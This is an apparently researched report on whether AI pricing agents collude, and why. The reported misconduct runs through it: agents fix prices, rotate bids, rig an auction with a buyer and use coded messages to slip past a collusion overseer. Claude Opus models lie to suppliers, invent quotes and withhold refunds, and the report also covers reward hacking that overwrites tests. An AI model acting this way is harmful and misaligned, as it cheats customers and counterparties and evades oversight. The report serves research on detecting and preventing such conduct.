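The settled sellers seldom punished each other. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. Lee did not force any price cuts, but these figures suggest that high prices lasted mainly because sellers stopped adjusting.

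This also determined who profited in the mixed markets. Gemini started with the highest prices and tended to keep them high, but its rivals gained more from this than it did. Against DeepSeek, Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. That difference gave DeepSeek's sellers 87 per cent of the monopoly gain and Gemini's 59 per cent. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order held when there was one seller of each model, but the paper's figures for that market put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

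Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others charge a little less and take more of the customers. The resemblance is weak evidence that the models copied the practice, because the same result occurs whenever one seller stops at a high price and another stops just below it.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. On average, mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the monopoly gain and single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The effects of particular mixes are also uncertain, as markets pairing Gemini with GPT captured 5 per cent in the first ten runs and 65 per cent in the next ten. It makes sense for a firm or regulator to test an agent against the models its rivals are likely to use, because tests against copies of itself may be badly misleading.

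Outside markets, agents' behaviour can also outlast its original cause. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that began cooperating when they were rewarded for it. They mostly continued after the reward stopped, but not after the experimenter wiped their memory. Because the task was not a market, this does not show how long sellers would keep a high price once it stopped being profitable.

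### How human sellers compare

If agents imitate people, one might expect their markets to resemble markets with human sellers. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that two people often collude in laboratory experiments, but four seldom do.

Language models partly match this pattern. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with different numbers of sellers. Two patient sellers charged 22 per cent above the competitive price, three charged 36 per cent above it, four 11 per cent and five 3 per cent. Part of the rise with three sellers comes from the percentage scale, because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices widens as sellers are added. If all these markets use the demand formula from the worked example, the four results are about 0.72, 0.78, 0.20 and 0.05 on the price index, so collusion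 is about as strong with three sellers as with two and mostly disappears with four.

Lee's Claude and Gemini markets don't fit the pattern. Four copies of either model captured more than 70 per cent of the monopoly gain, which four people would rarely do.

Even a perfect match would be only weak evidence of imitation, because incentives also make collusion harder with more sellers. With four sellers, the best undercut earns 0.355 in a single round, compared with 0.201 for holding the monopoly price and 0.082 under competition. The discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.56. Q-learners, which had no people to imitate, also earned less of the monopoly gain as their number grew.

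The threshold of 0.56 is still low enough for patient sellers to collude. Four people seldom do, perhaps partly because they have to settle on a price without discussing it. Copies of one model hardly face this problem, since all four Gemini sellers open at 3.00 without coordinating. A market with four different models is a fairer comparison with four people, and in Lee's version half the runs ended close to competition and only three close to monopoly. That looks more like how people behave, although the erratic GPT seller accounts for some of the result.

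The experiments also differ in that Huck and colleagues' subjects played for real money and chose quantities rather than prices, which usually changes how rivals respond to each other. It is also unclear whether imitation should make a model behave like people in a laboratory. Its training text contains far more about companies than about experimental subjects, and a cartel that lasted for years leaves a longer written record than four sellers who never formed one.

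## Changing what a model has read

If a pricing agent imitates the businesspeople in its training text, a model trained on different text should price differently. The most direct test is to train two models that differ only in some of their text and put both in the same market. Experiments that change only the prompt, the rival or the payoffs don't change the training text, so researchers have to guess its influence from what the agents do.

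Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies a model's training text about business conduct, cartels or competition law, or to have traced a collusive price back to particular training documents. The closest studies vary text about how AI systems behave, or train a model on worked examples of choices in simple games. They give some idea of how far training text can change a model's conduct, and how much of that change remains after post-training.

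### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. For one model they removed most of that text. For others they added synthetic articles, lecture transcripts and plot summaries in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the harmful or the safe option. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. They also tried adding such documents only at the very end of pretraining.

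Each test question described a scenario in which an AI could, for instance, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and offered two answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers to 2,671 questions whose scenarios the added documents covered.

| Text about AI in training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
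| Harmful conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Harmful conduct added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Safe conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Safe conduct added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding text about safe conduct throughout training cut harmful answers from 40 to 6 per cent even on 1,503 further questions with no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

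Every model received the same post-training, which shrank the differences between them but didn't remove them. Harmful text added at the end put a model 29 points above the one with ordinary text before post-training and 11 points above it afterwards. For safe text added throughout, the gap shrank from 36 points to 22. Unexpectedly, the model that read about harmful conduct throughout ended up better behaved than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad conduct more easily when the model has seen plenty of it. This result weakens the case for preventing collusion by deleting cartel cases, as does the finding that removing text about AI made only a 4-point difference after post-training.

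Each model was trained only once, though, and picking one of two written options is a long way from setting prices for 300 rounds.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reported preliminary work at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, for instance by overwriting the test that a piece of code has to pass. One set of training documents described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another described a Claude that never does it. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. The largest model tested reward hacked in 4.7 per cent of its responses before training on the documents, 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and 3.5 per cent after training on the second. However, one model did not hack more after the first set, and the smallest did not hack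 less after the second.

Realistic post-training brought attempts to overwrite tests back to about zero. Milder reward hacking stayed slightly higher under every method, though some of these increases may be due to chance. In a more worrying side experiment, the experimenters trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, after post-training had made reward-seeking rare. The models that had read the first set of documents then showed much more reward-seeking than the others. Training a pricing agent further on profit, as Tran and Yu did with small models, might bring back old behavior in the same way.

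There is less evidence that such text has a lasting effect on larger models with more thorough post-training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers took 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, trained a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on either the harmful or the safe ones, and then trained it to reason. The two versions still differed slightly on the original questions, but there was no consistent difference in realistic conversations and agent tasks. On one test, the model trained on the harmful documents behaved better. OpenAI left out safety training, so the reasoning training was apparently enough to remove most of the effect.

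The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on documents about Claude's written principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour even on tests unlike the documents. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models match people's choices in psychology experiments better before post-training than after, and that the gap has widened in newer generations. This suggests that post-training weakens imitation. If agents collude because they imitate people, the imitation should be strongest in models without post-training, which firms have little reason to use to set prices.

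### Profit against a charter

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to business conduct. It puts a model in charge of trading ships. Between pretraining and post-training, open models were trained on up to a billion tokens of extra documents. Some models got documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others got documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. The setting is fictional, so the charter's rules could not have been in the models' earlier training data.

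The experimenters then trained each model further, or fine-tuned it, on 8,192 examples of the task, which was to choose one of five ships for a trading run. In every example, the profitable ship was also the one the charter required, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive to have. When the two motives later called for different ships, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, and took the profitable option 92 per cent of the time if it had read about profit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical fine-tuning can leave two models with different values, depending on what they read beforehand.

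Documents about how dispatchers behave determined what the model did in a case that its examples left open. Imitation would require the same kind of influence when a model is asked for long-run profit, a request that also leaves much of its behavior open.

The effect was fragile, however. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the other motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46 per cent of the time. The charter model also began to follow the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose. In conversation it still described the charter correctly and endorsed it as readily as before. A firm would therefore learn little about how such a model would set prices by asking it about competition law.

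Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a smaller model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning. When the model reasoned step by step, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the profitable ship.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model trained on about 200 million tokens of text presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour still became misaligned in other ways once it had learned to reward hack.

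For pricing, all this suggests that a little training on actual decisions could outweigh a lot of reading about how firms behave.

### Four hundred worked choices

One study has changed a model's training and then tested it in the two-seller market. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen fine-tuned GPT-4o on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They trained one self-interested agent and one moral agent on 400 examples each, none of which mentions a price. Each example gives the payoffs, the reasoning and then the best strategy for that kind of agent.

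The self-interested agent maximises its expected payoff:

$$u_{\text{self}}(x)=\sum_{\zeta}\eta(x,\hat y,\zeta)\,\pi(\zeta).$$

Here $x$ is its own strategy, $\hat y$ is the strategy it expects from the other player, $\zeta$ is one possible course of play, $\eta$ is the probability of that course and $\pi$ is the agent's own payoff from it. The moral agent gives some weight to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy:

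$$u_{\text{moral}}(x)=(1-\kappa)\sum_{\zeta}\eta(x,\hat y,\zeta)\,\pi(\zeta)+\kappa\sum_{\zeta}\eta(x,x,\zeta)\,\pi(\zeta),\qquad \kappa=0.5.$$

The second sum is a version of Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted this way.

In one example, the players get 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. Both agents expect others to act as people did in an earlier laboratory experiment, where 33 per cent cooperated when moving first, 28 per cent cooperated after the first player cooperated, and 11 per cent cooperated after a defection. The self-interested agent always defects when it moves second, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. When it moves first it cooperates, because that earns $0.28\times81+0.72\times34=47.2$ on average, compared with 43.7 for defecting.

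The moral agent also returns cooperation. That lowers its expected payoff against an ordinary opponent from 51.2 to 49.7, averaged over both roles, but raises its payoff against a copy of itself from 62 to 81. With equal weights, the average of the two payoffs rises from 56.6 to 65.3.

Lu and colleagues then ran pairs of each agent in the market for 300 rounds, three times per prompt, using Fish and colleagues' two prompts. These are average prices over the last 20 rounds, with the price index in brackets:

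| Sellers | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 1.838 (0.81) | 1.528 (0.12) |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 (0.56) | 1.475 (0.00) |
| Two moral agents | 1.639 (0.37) | 1.436 (−0.08) |

Fine-tuning on 400 examples about an abstract game changed prices in a market. The choice of prompt still affected prices more than the fine-tuning did, and with the profit prompt all three pairs stayed above the competitive price. A mixed pair set prices in between, at 1.66 for the self-interested agent and 1.68 for the moral one.

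It is tempting to conclude that the moral agent charged less because it was moral. But its formula implies the opposite. A seller that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, because that question leads towards the monopoly price. For two such sellers in a single round, the conditions from the worked example become

$$(p-1)\bigl(1-(1+\kappa)q\bigr)=\mu,$$

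which gives the competitive price at $\kappa=0$, the monopoly price at $\kappa=1$ and about 1.71 at $\kappa=0.5$. The moral agents charged less than this with both prompts, and with the undercutting prompt they went below the competitive price. Lu and colleagues call that consistent with Kantian preferences, but customers do not appear in the formula, so it gives the agents no reason to charge so little. Perhaps the model took a more general lesson from the examples, such as being considerate, or perhaps it just priced badly.

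The self-interested agent did not fully learn its formula either. In a game where the second player can keep an investor's money or return part of it, keeping it all always earns the second player more, but this agent returned part of the money 55 per cent of the time.

The experiment also lacks a control. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered prices with both prompts, and 400 worked examples in arithmetic might have done the same by making the model calculate more carefully. With three runs per pair, some of the differences could be due to chance.

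GPT-4o's behaviour before the fine-tuning may be better evidence about imitation. When it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, and it hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. Neither result looks like imitation of how ordinary people behave, but the models could be imitating how people describe good conduct or how economists describe rational players.

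### Copying a practice or meeting an expectation

The studies of AI text may not apply to business text. Tice and colleagues' documents are about AI systems, and their test tells the model that it is one. Hu and colleagues' documents even name Claude. A model that reads thousands of accounts of what AIs do, and is then told that it is an AI, may behave as those accounts describe because it has learned a description of itself. Someone who copies a trade practice instead watches how others do a job and then does it the same way.

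Most business text is about people and companies. It would affect a pricing agent the way the AI documents did only if the model treated itself as one of them. The model might do so, since the prompt gives it a manager's job, but the results for AI text do not show that it would.

Fish and colleagues suspect that models learn collusive pricing from two sources, antitrust cases and research papers like their own. An antitrust case describes what managers did, so a model that learned from it would be copying a practice. A model that read a paper reporting that GPT-4 sellers keep prices high could instead learn how AI sellers are expected to behave. Filtering court cases out of the training data would not stop a model from learning this from the papers.

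OpenAI's researchers also point out that reading about AI misconduct may help a model recognise an evaluation, and so improve its behaviour only during the evaluation. They found that models trained on either harmful or safe documents behaved as well in conversation as models given no extra documents, or better, perhaps because both kinds of document drew attention to the subject. Documents for and against cartels could have a similar shared effect, so it would not be enough to compare a model that has read about cartels with one that has read nothing extra.

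### An experiment on business text

An experiment that settled the point could start from an open model as large as the one in the shipping study, because most of the smaller models in Tran and Yu's tests followed rules about numbers. Each copy of the model would read a few hundred million tokens of added documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then go through identical post-training. The copies would differ only in the subject of those documents:

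- people who collude successfully, such as managers who follow a price leader, divide up customers or warn each other against price wars
- the same accounts, with AI pricing agents in place of the managers
- firms that undercut their rivals and do well out of it
- competition law, including judgments and compliance manuals
- the theory of repeated games, without any firms
- as a control, business text of the same length and style about matters such as recruitment and warehousing.

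The documents should leave out specific prices and markups, because a model that had only learned a number from them could appear to have learned a strategy.

Each model would then set prices against a copy of itself, both before and after post-training. These tests would use Fish and colleagues' two prompts, several currencies, and at least 21 runs per prompt, the number they used. Forcing a seller to cut its price would show whether the added text changed how the sellers respond to each other or only how much they charge.

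Higher prices after reading about cartels would still have two possible explanations. The model may be copying what the managers did, or it may have learned that rivals tend to follow a price rise, which makes it sensible to raise its own price. To separate these explanations, the experimenters can program a rival to raise its price from 1.473 to 1.925 and keep it there whatever happens. The model would then earn 0.337 a round by matching the rival, or 0.412 by charging 1.66, with no risk of punishment. A model that reasons about incentives should discover that the lower price earns more within about a hundred rounds, since GPT-4 could find a monopolist's best price by trial. A model that copies firms that follow price rises would stay near 1.925.

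| Explanation | After text about human cartels | After text about AI cartels | Against the rival that never reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of business practice | Prices rise | Prices rise less, or not at all | Stays near 1.925 |
| Expectations about AI sellers | Little change | Prices rise | Stays near 1.925 only after the AI text |
| A fixed rule | No change | No change | Charges its usual price or markup |
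| Following the instruction | No change | No change | Depends on the wording of the goal |
| Incentive reasoning | Prices rise only if the model now expects rivals to follow | The same | Moves to about 1.66 |

The effect of the competition law text is harder to predict, because judgments also describe the cartels' methods. If prices rose after the model was trained on judgments but not after it was trained on compliance manuals, it would probably be learning the methods and disregarding the verdicts. The game theory text is included to test another explanation, that the added text only teaches the model that patience is profitable. This would be plausible if the game theory text raised prices as much as the stories about managers did.

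A negative result would need careful interpretation, because every open model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business, and a few hundred million more tokens may add nothing new. A stronger test would exclude such text from the start, which means pretraining a new model for each condition. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, for a model that may well be too small to set prices sensibly. Adding documents late takes far less compute and, in their results, had the larger effect before post-training, so it is the obvious place to begin.

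## Sellers that can message one another

Most of the sellers described so far could influence each other only through their prices. Sellers that can message one another can also collude explicitly, which is how human cartels usually work and what competition law mainly forbids.

Messages help sellers agree on a price but don't ensure that they keep to it. Sellers could sustain many different prices, and without messages they have to settle on one by trial and error, whereas a single message can name a price. But undercutting still pays in the short run, so a promise to hold the price means little unless breaking it is penalized. When Tran and Yu let traders talk, the traders mostly proposed acting together but never threatened or punished anyone.

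### A double auction for heavy metals

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, built a market where the buyers were also language models. Five sellers and five buyers, each representing an industrial company, trade an unspecified heavy metal for 30 rounds. Each lot costs the sellers $80 and is worth $100 to the buyers. In each round, a seller can post an ask, the lowest price it will accept, and a buyer can post a bid, the highest price it will pay. The auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the matched agents trade one lot at the average of the two prices, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 give a price of $93.

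The prompt tells each seller to secure "maximum profitability" for its company and to plan using "prior research of game theory, logic, and market economics". A seller can send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it before the next round. The prompt does not suggest what to write, though Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat the channel itself as a hint to collude.

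The experiment had ten sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they could not, all using GPT-4.1. With messages, the sellers' average ask stayed above $90, and their asks grew more alike as the session went on. Without messages, they stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit | Lots sold (approx.) |
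|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| The same, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| The same, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| The same, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is approximate because it is the profit divided by the average margin. The sellers that could message one another charged more but sold far fewer lots. They seem to have earned less, although the profit without messages is very uncertain, with an interval from $385 to $919. Ten agents that traded at $90 in every round would have sold 150 lots and earned the sellers $1,500.

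It is unclear whether the sellers formed a cartel. With five lots on offer and five wanted, any price between $80 and $100 clears this market, and the $90 benchmark is a convention that splits the gain equally between buyers and sellers. Sellers who ask $96 may therefore be bargaining hard with the buyers, which they can do without any agreement among themselves.

The pressure came in a message from the company's CEO, who warned that management was tracking the average price of each seller's closed trades and that a seller without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". Asks rose well above $90 and stayed there. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the urgency may have instilled a collusive mindset. A simpler explanation is that the sellers did what the score rewarded. An agent judged on its average price should turn down low-priced trades even if its total profit falls, as happened here.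 One seller cited the CEO's emphasis on average prices when it urged the others to "remain disciplined above $96.57". The clearest effect in the study is therefore consistent with sellers obeying an instruction, and a firm could avoid it by rewarding total profit instead.

The overseer was another agent that read the sellers' messages and rated them for collusion. Sellers were warned in the prompt that they would lose their licence if they colluded, and a single top rating for collusion limited everyone's messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Trade prices were lowest with the overseer, though some sellers kept trying to coordinate with messages such as "wait" or a downward arrow. When the CEO's message was added, the overseer made almost no difference to the price.

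The choice of model mattered less. In a separate set of sessions with a mixture of buyers, GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, because the Claude sellers lowered their asks more readily to get a deal. Groups of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 and earned the most, at $638, compared with $603 and $536. The intervals for all these figures overlap.

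GPT-4.1-mini scored collusion by reading each seller's written reasoning for the round and rating it from 1 to 4 for attempts to coordinate. Sellers with the channel scored higher, and sellers under pressure from the CEO scored very high from the start. Agrawal and colleagues left the messages out of the rating to see how much intent the reasoning alone showed. But a seller that has just received a message about seller unity will probably mention unity in its reasoning, so the channel can raise the score even if it doesn't change the seller's pricing. The rater nearly always gave the same score when it rated a round ten times, but this doesn't show that a person would have agreed with it.

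### An optional chat channel

Agents talked much more bluntly in the LessWrong auction with the fictitious exchange and the 20-millisecond delay. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes games of eight rounds with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Buyers submit sealed bids, sellers submit sealed asks, and a matched pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices. Any agent can privately message any other over a channel described in the prompt as similar to WhatsApp, or send an empty message to stay silent. OpenAI's model o3 then read the game logs and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10.

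| Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| o3 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4, without reasoning | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning | 19% |

Four other models fell between 30 and 57 per cent. The two DeepSeek models are the most useful comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, so they were trained on much the same text. R1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, scored high almost three times as often as the other. Post-training evidently affects how readily a model proposes a cartel, and reasoning may make such proposals more likely.

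The percentages need some caution because several models could play in one game, so a model's score depends partly on the other models in it, and because one message in the post appears under the names of two different models. The post shows that agents proposed and agreed on prices, but it gives no prices or profits from games without the messaging channel, so it doesn't show what they gained by agreeing.

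Some of the conduct that o3 marked as illegal is also hard to call a cartel. In further games, sellers could not message other sellers, so they made arrangements with buyers. DeepSeek R1 told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, for a trade at the midpoint of 32. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are normally just doing business, but these two were getting round the auction at the expense of other traders. The very low ask put the seller first in line for a match, and the buyer's high bid brought the midpoint back up. Few business texts have probably described this trick, because it depends on the auction's odd pricing rule. It is therefore among the better evidence in these experiments that an agent worked out what would be profitable.

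The prompt probably shaped the results. It gave each agent the single goal of maximising profit over the session and included the line "Your function is solely as an execution algorithm". It also assigned portfolio strategy and risk checks to another system, outside the agent's mandate. A model that might otherwise have raised a legal concern could reasonably have treated that as outside its role too.

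The post reports no games without the line, so its effect is unknown. The GPT-4.1 sellers in the metals auction coordinated without any such line, so agents don't need it to start discussing prices. But the line may well explain how often and how openly the sellers discussed them here. Wording can have large effects on these agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a prompt against collusion lowered prices almost to cost. The post suggests adding a rule that agents must comply with antitrust law, but leaves testing it for later.

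### How the messages compare with human cartels

In one game, Grok 4 wrote to the other sellers, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". Taking turns to win is a classic form of bid-rigging. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment took turns winning switchgear contracts, on a schedule tied to the phases of the moon.

The agents colluded as human cartels do, but they talked about it more openly. The electrical manufacturers called their meetings "choir practice" and their attendance list the "Christmas card list" because they knew what would happen if anyone found out. Grok 4 and most of the other models in these games named prices and asked each other to agree. That wording is closer to how a court judgment or a textbook describes a cartel than to how its members talk, so if the agents were copying, they may have been copying such descriptions.

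Other agents were more guarded. Neves and Bussmann let pairs of sellers talk before setting prices and published some of the messages between two Gemini sellers. In round 17, one asked whether the other had considered "price collusion", then agreed that "a more subtle approach" was preferable. They settled on increases of 5 to 10 cents, or up to 15 if the seller explained why. By round 119, one was writing that "explicit collusion is off the table", and the other wanted coordination "without raising any red flags". Agreeing on a range for the next price rise is explicit collusion, whatever the sellers call it. These agents had evidently learned, perhaps from post-training, that the word was forbidden, but they still colluded.

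Yet in all three pairings of model and language, the sellers' average profit was lower when they could message one another. Every seller that could do so earned less than the competitive profit, which a reader could not have guessed from the transcripts. With only one run per pairing, this doesn't show that messaging lowers profits.

*Colosseum* (2026), which presents a method for auditing teams of agents meant to cooperate on a shared task, found a similar gap between plans and actions. Most models showed some tendency to collude against the rest of the team when given a secret channel. But agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that were not collusive, a pattern the paper calls "collusion on paper", with little effect on the task.

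### Anthropic's sellers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) briefly describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents competed on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In round 1, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

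Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone does not establish it. If the goods were identical, competing sellers would also match prices, close to the wholesale cost, because any seller charging slightly more would lose its customers. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how high the matched prices were, and the account gives no prices apart from a wholesale cost of 10 in the quoted message. It also does not name the goods, print the full instructions or compare models in this game.

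Anthropic's explanation is conformity, rather than imitation or incentives. Copies of a model in similar situations tend to do the same thing, so the differences that drive competition disappear. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently gave their first code branch the same name. Agents that behave this similarly could easily arrive at the same price without discussing it. But conformity can also break up a cartel. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

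If conformity causes the collusion, mixing different models in a market should reduce it more than changing their training text would. Lee's mixed markets give only weak support for this, because the effect of mixing was inconsistent. Futurism reported that Claude agents running simulated vending machines also formed a price cartel, so collusion is not limited to one game.

### A real market with no reported cartel

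Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without checking with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

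These agents could write whatever they liked to each other, and real money was at stake. Anthropic reports no coordination among sellers, but it doesn't report having looked for any. It also says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. Two sellers can fix a price only if buyers would otherwise choose between them, and most of these sellers had no close rival. The more than 500 items included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Each item also sold at most once, so a cartel would have had little future profit to protect, and an agent reasoning about incentives would have had no reason to propose one.

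Anthropic also ran three unannounced copies of the market. In two of them, a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced Opus 4.5 for about half the owners. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Owners who told their agents to bargain aggressively had also asked for higher prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for that, the instruction had no significant effect on results. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a few words in the prompt changed prices a great deal.

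Project Deal contains a clear case of imitation. One agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects Claude was playing a human chatting online. The new home did not exist. Like GPT-4's production team, it was an invented detail of the kind people mention in such messages. So agents do copy the way people write in a marketplace, but in this market the copying did not lead to a cartel.

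### Cartel language as evidence

Messages about price floors and discipline show that the agents were trained on text about markets, but not that they learned to run cartels from people. An agent with another motive would write much the same thing. Suppose an agent has worked out from the payoffs alone that all sellers would gain from a floor of 63. It would have to propose the floor in words the other agents understand, and those are the words people use. "No undercutting" is the shortest way to say it.

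The content of a message can be better evidence than its style of whether an agent is reasoning or imitating people. R1's arrangement with the buyer suggests reasoning, because it fits the rules of that auction and little else. A message that fits human business but not the agent's own market suggests imitation. The offer to share out niches in Anthropic's game would be a good example if the game had no niches to share, but Anthropic does not say whether it did. The talking sellers in the metals auction and in Neves and Bussmann's market also kept up conduct that earned them less than ordinary trade would have. That counts against successful reasoning about incentives, though bad reasoning could have led to the same conduct.

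If training text supplies only the vocabulary of collusion, a developer who removed accounts of cartels from it would change how agents phrase their proposals but not the prices they set. The change might also make collusion harder to detect, because investigators would no longer have plainly worded messages to find.

A better test would remove the reason to collude while still letting sellers message one another. Suppose each seller has its own customers, who never switch to another seller. Its best price then doesn't depend on what the others charge, so it gains nothing from an agreement on prices. An agent that reasons about incentives might still ask the others what they have learned about demand, but it would have no use for a price floor or a rota. An agent that proposed one anyway would be repeating what sellers say to each other in the text it was trained on.

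## Vending-Bench: cartels, broken truces and pressure on rivals

The agents in the earlier experiments could set prices or place orders, and some could send messages. A real business has many more ways to make money, including dishonest ones. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has language models run a simulated small business, with suppliers to bargain with, customers to satisfy and, in one version, rivals at the same location. It has tested successive models this way, so its results also show how business conduct changes between model versions.

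### One machine for one year

Andon Labs' web page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make money. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries can arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The location costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

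Andon Labs gives the model a human name, Charles Paxton, but tells it that it is "an autonomous AI agent". The company tells it to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and warns that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email one another and trade goods, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the models in the July 2026 games knew their rivals were AIs but not which ones, because each wrote under a human pseudonym. They could report a rival to the management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

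### Opus 4.6 and its partners

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,018 when it ran a machine alone, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the Arena, it organised a cartel. According to Claude World, a website that summarised Andon Labs' findings, it recruited all three rivals, and they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism reported that when the price of water reached $3, the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

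Opus 4.6 treated its partners no better than its customers. It sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied having done so several simulated months later. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

Opus 4.6 also used tactics that did not involve rivals. It falsely told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", and got 40 per cent off. It claimed to have quotes for crisps at 50 to 80 cents that no supplier had given. The business magazine Inc. reported that the model offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes.

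### Did honest sellers earn less?

Opus 4.7 behaved much like Opus 4.6. It invented price quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. Andon Labs found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited real prices to its suppliers and refunded everyone, yet made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 was ahead, with $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

GPT-5.5 used cleaner tactics and won when it had rivals. Its tactics may not be the reason, since it may simply be better at pricing against competitors. Andon Labs also reported that GPT-5.5 took part in price cartels, but oddly still described its conduct as free of misconduct.

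*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their lying or pressure on rivals' supplies. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, and lost to both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. At first glance, these results suggest that honesty lowers earnings.

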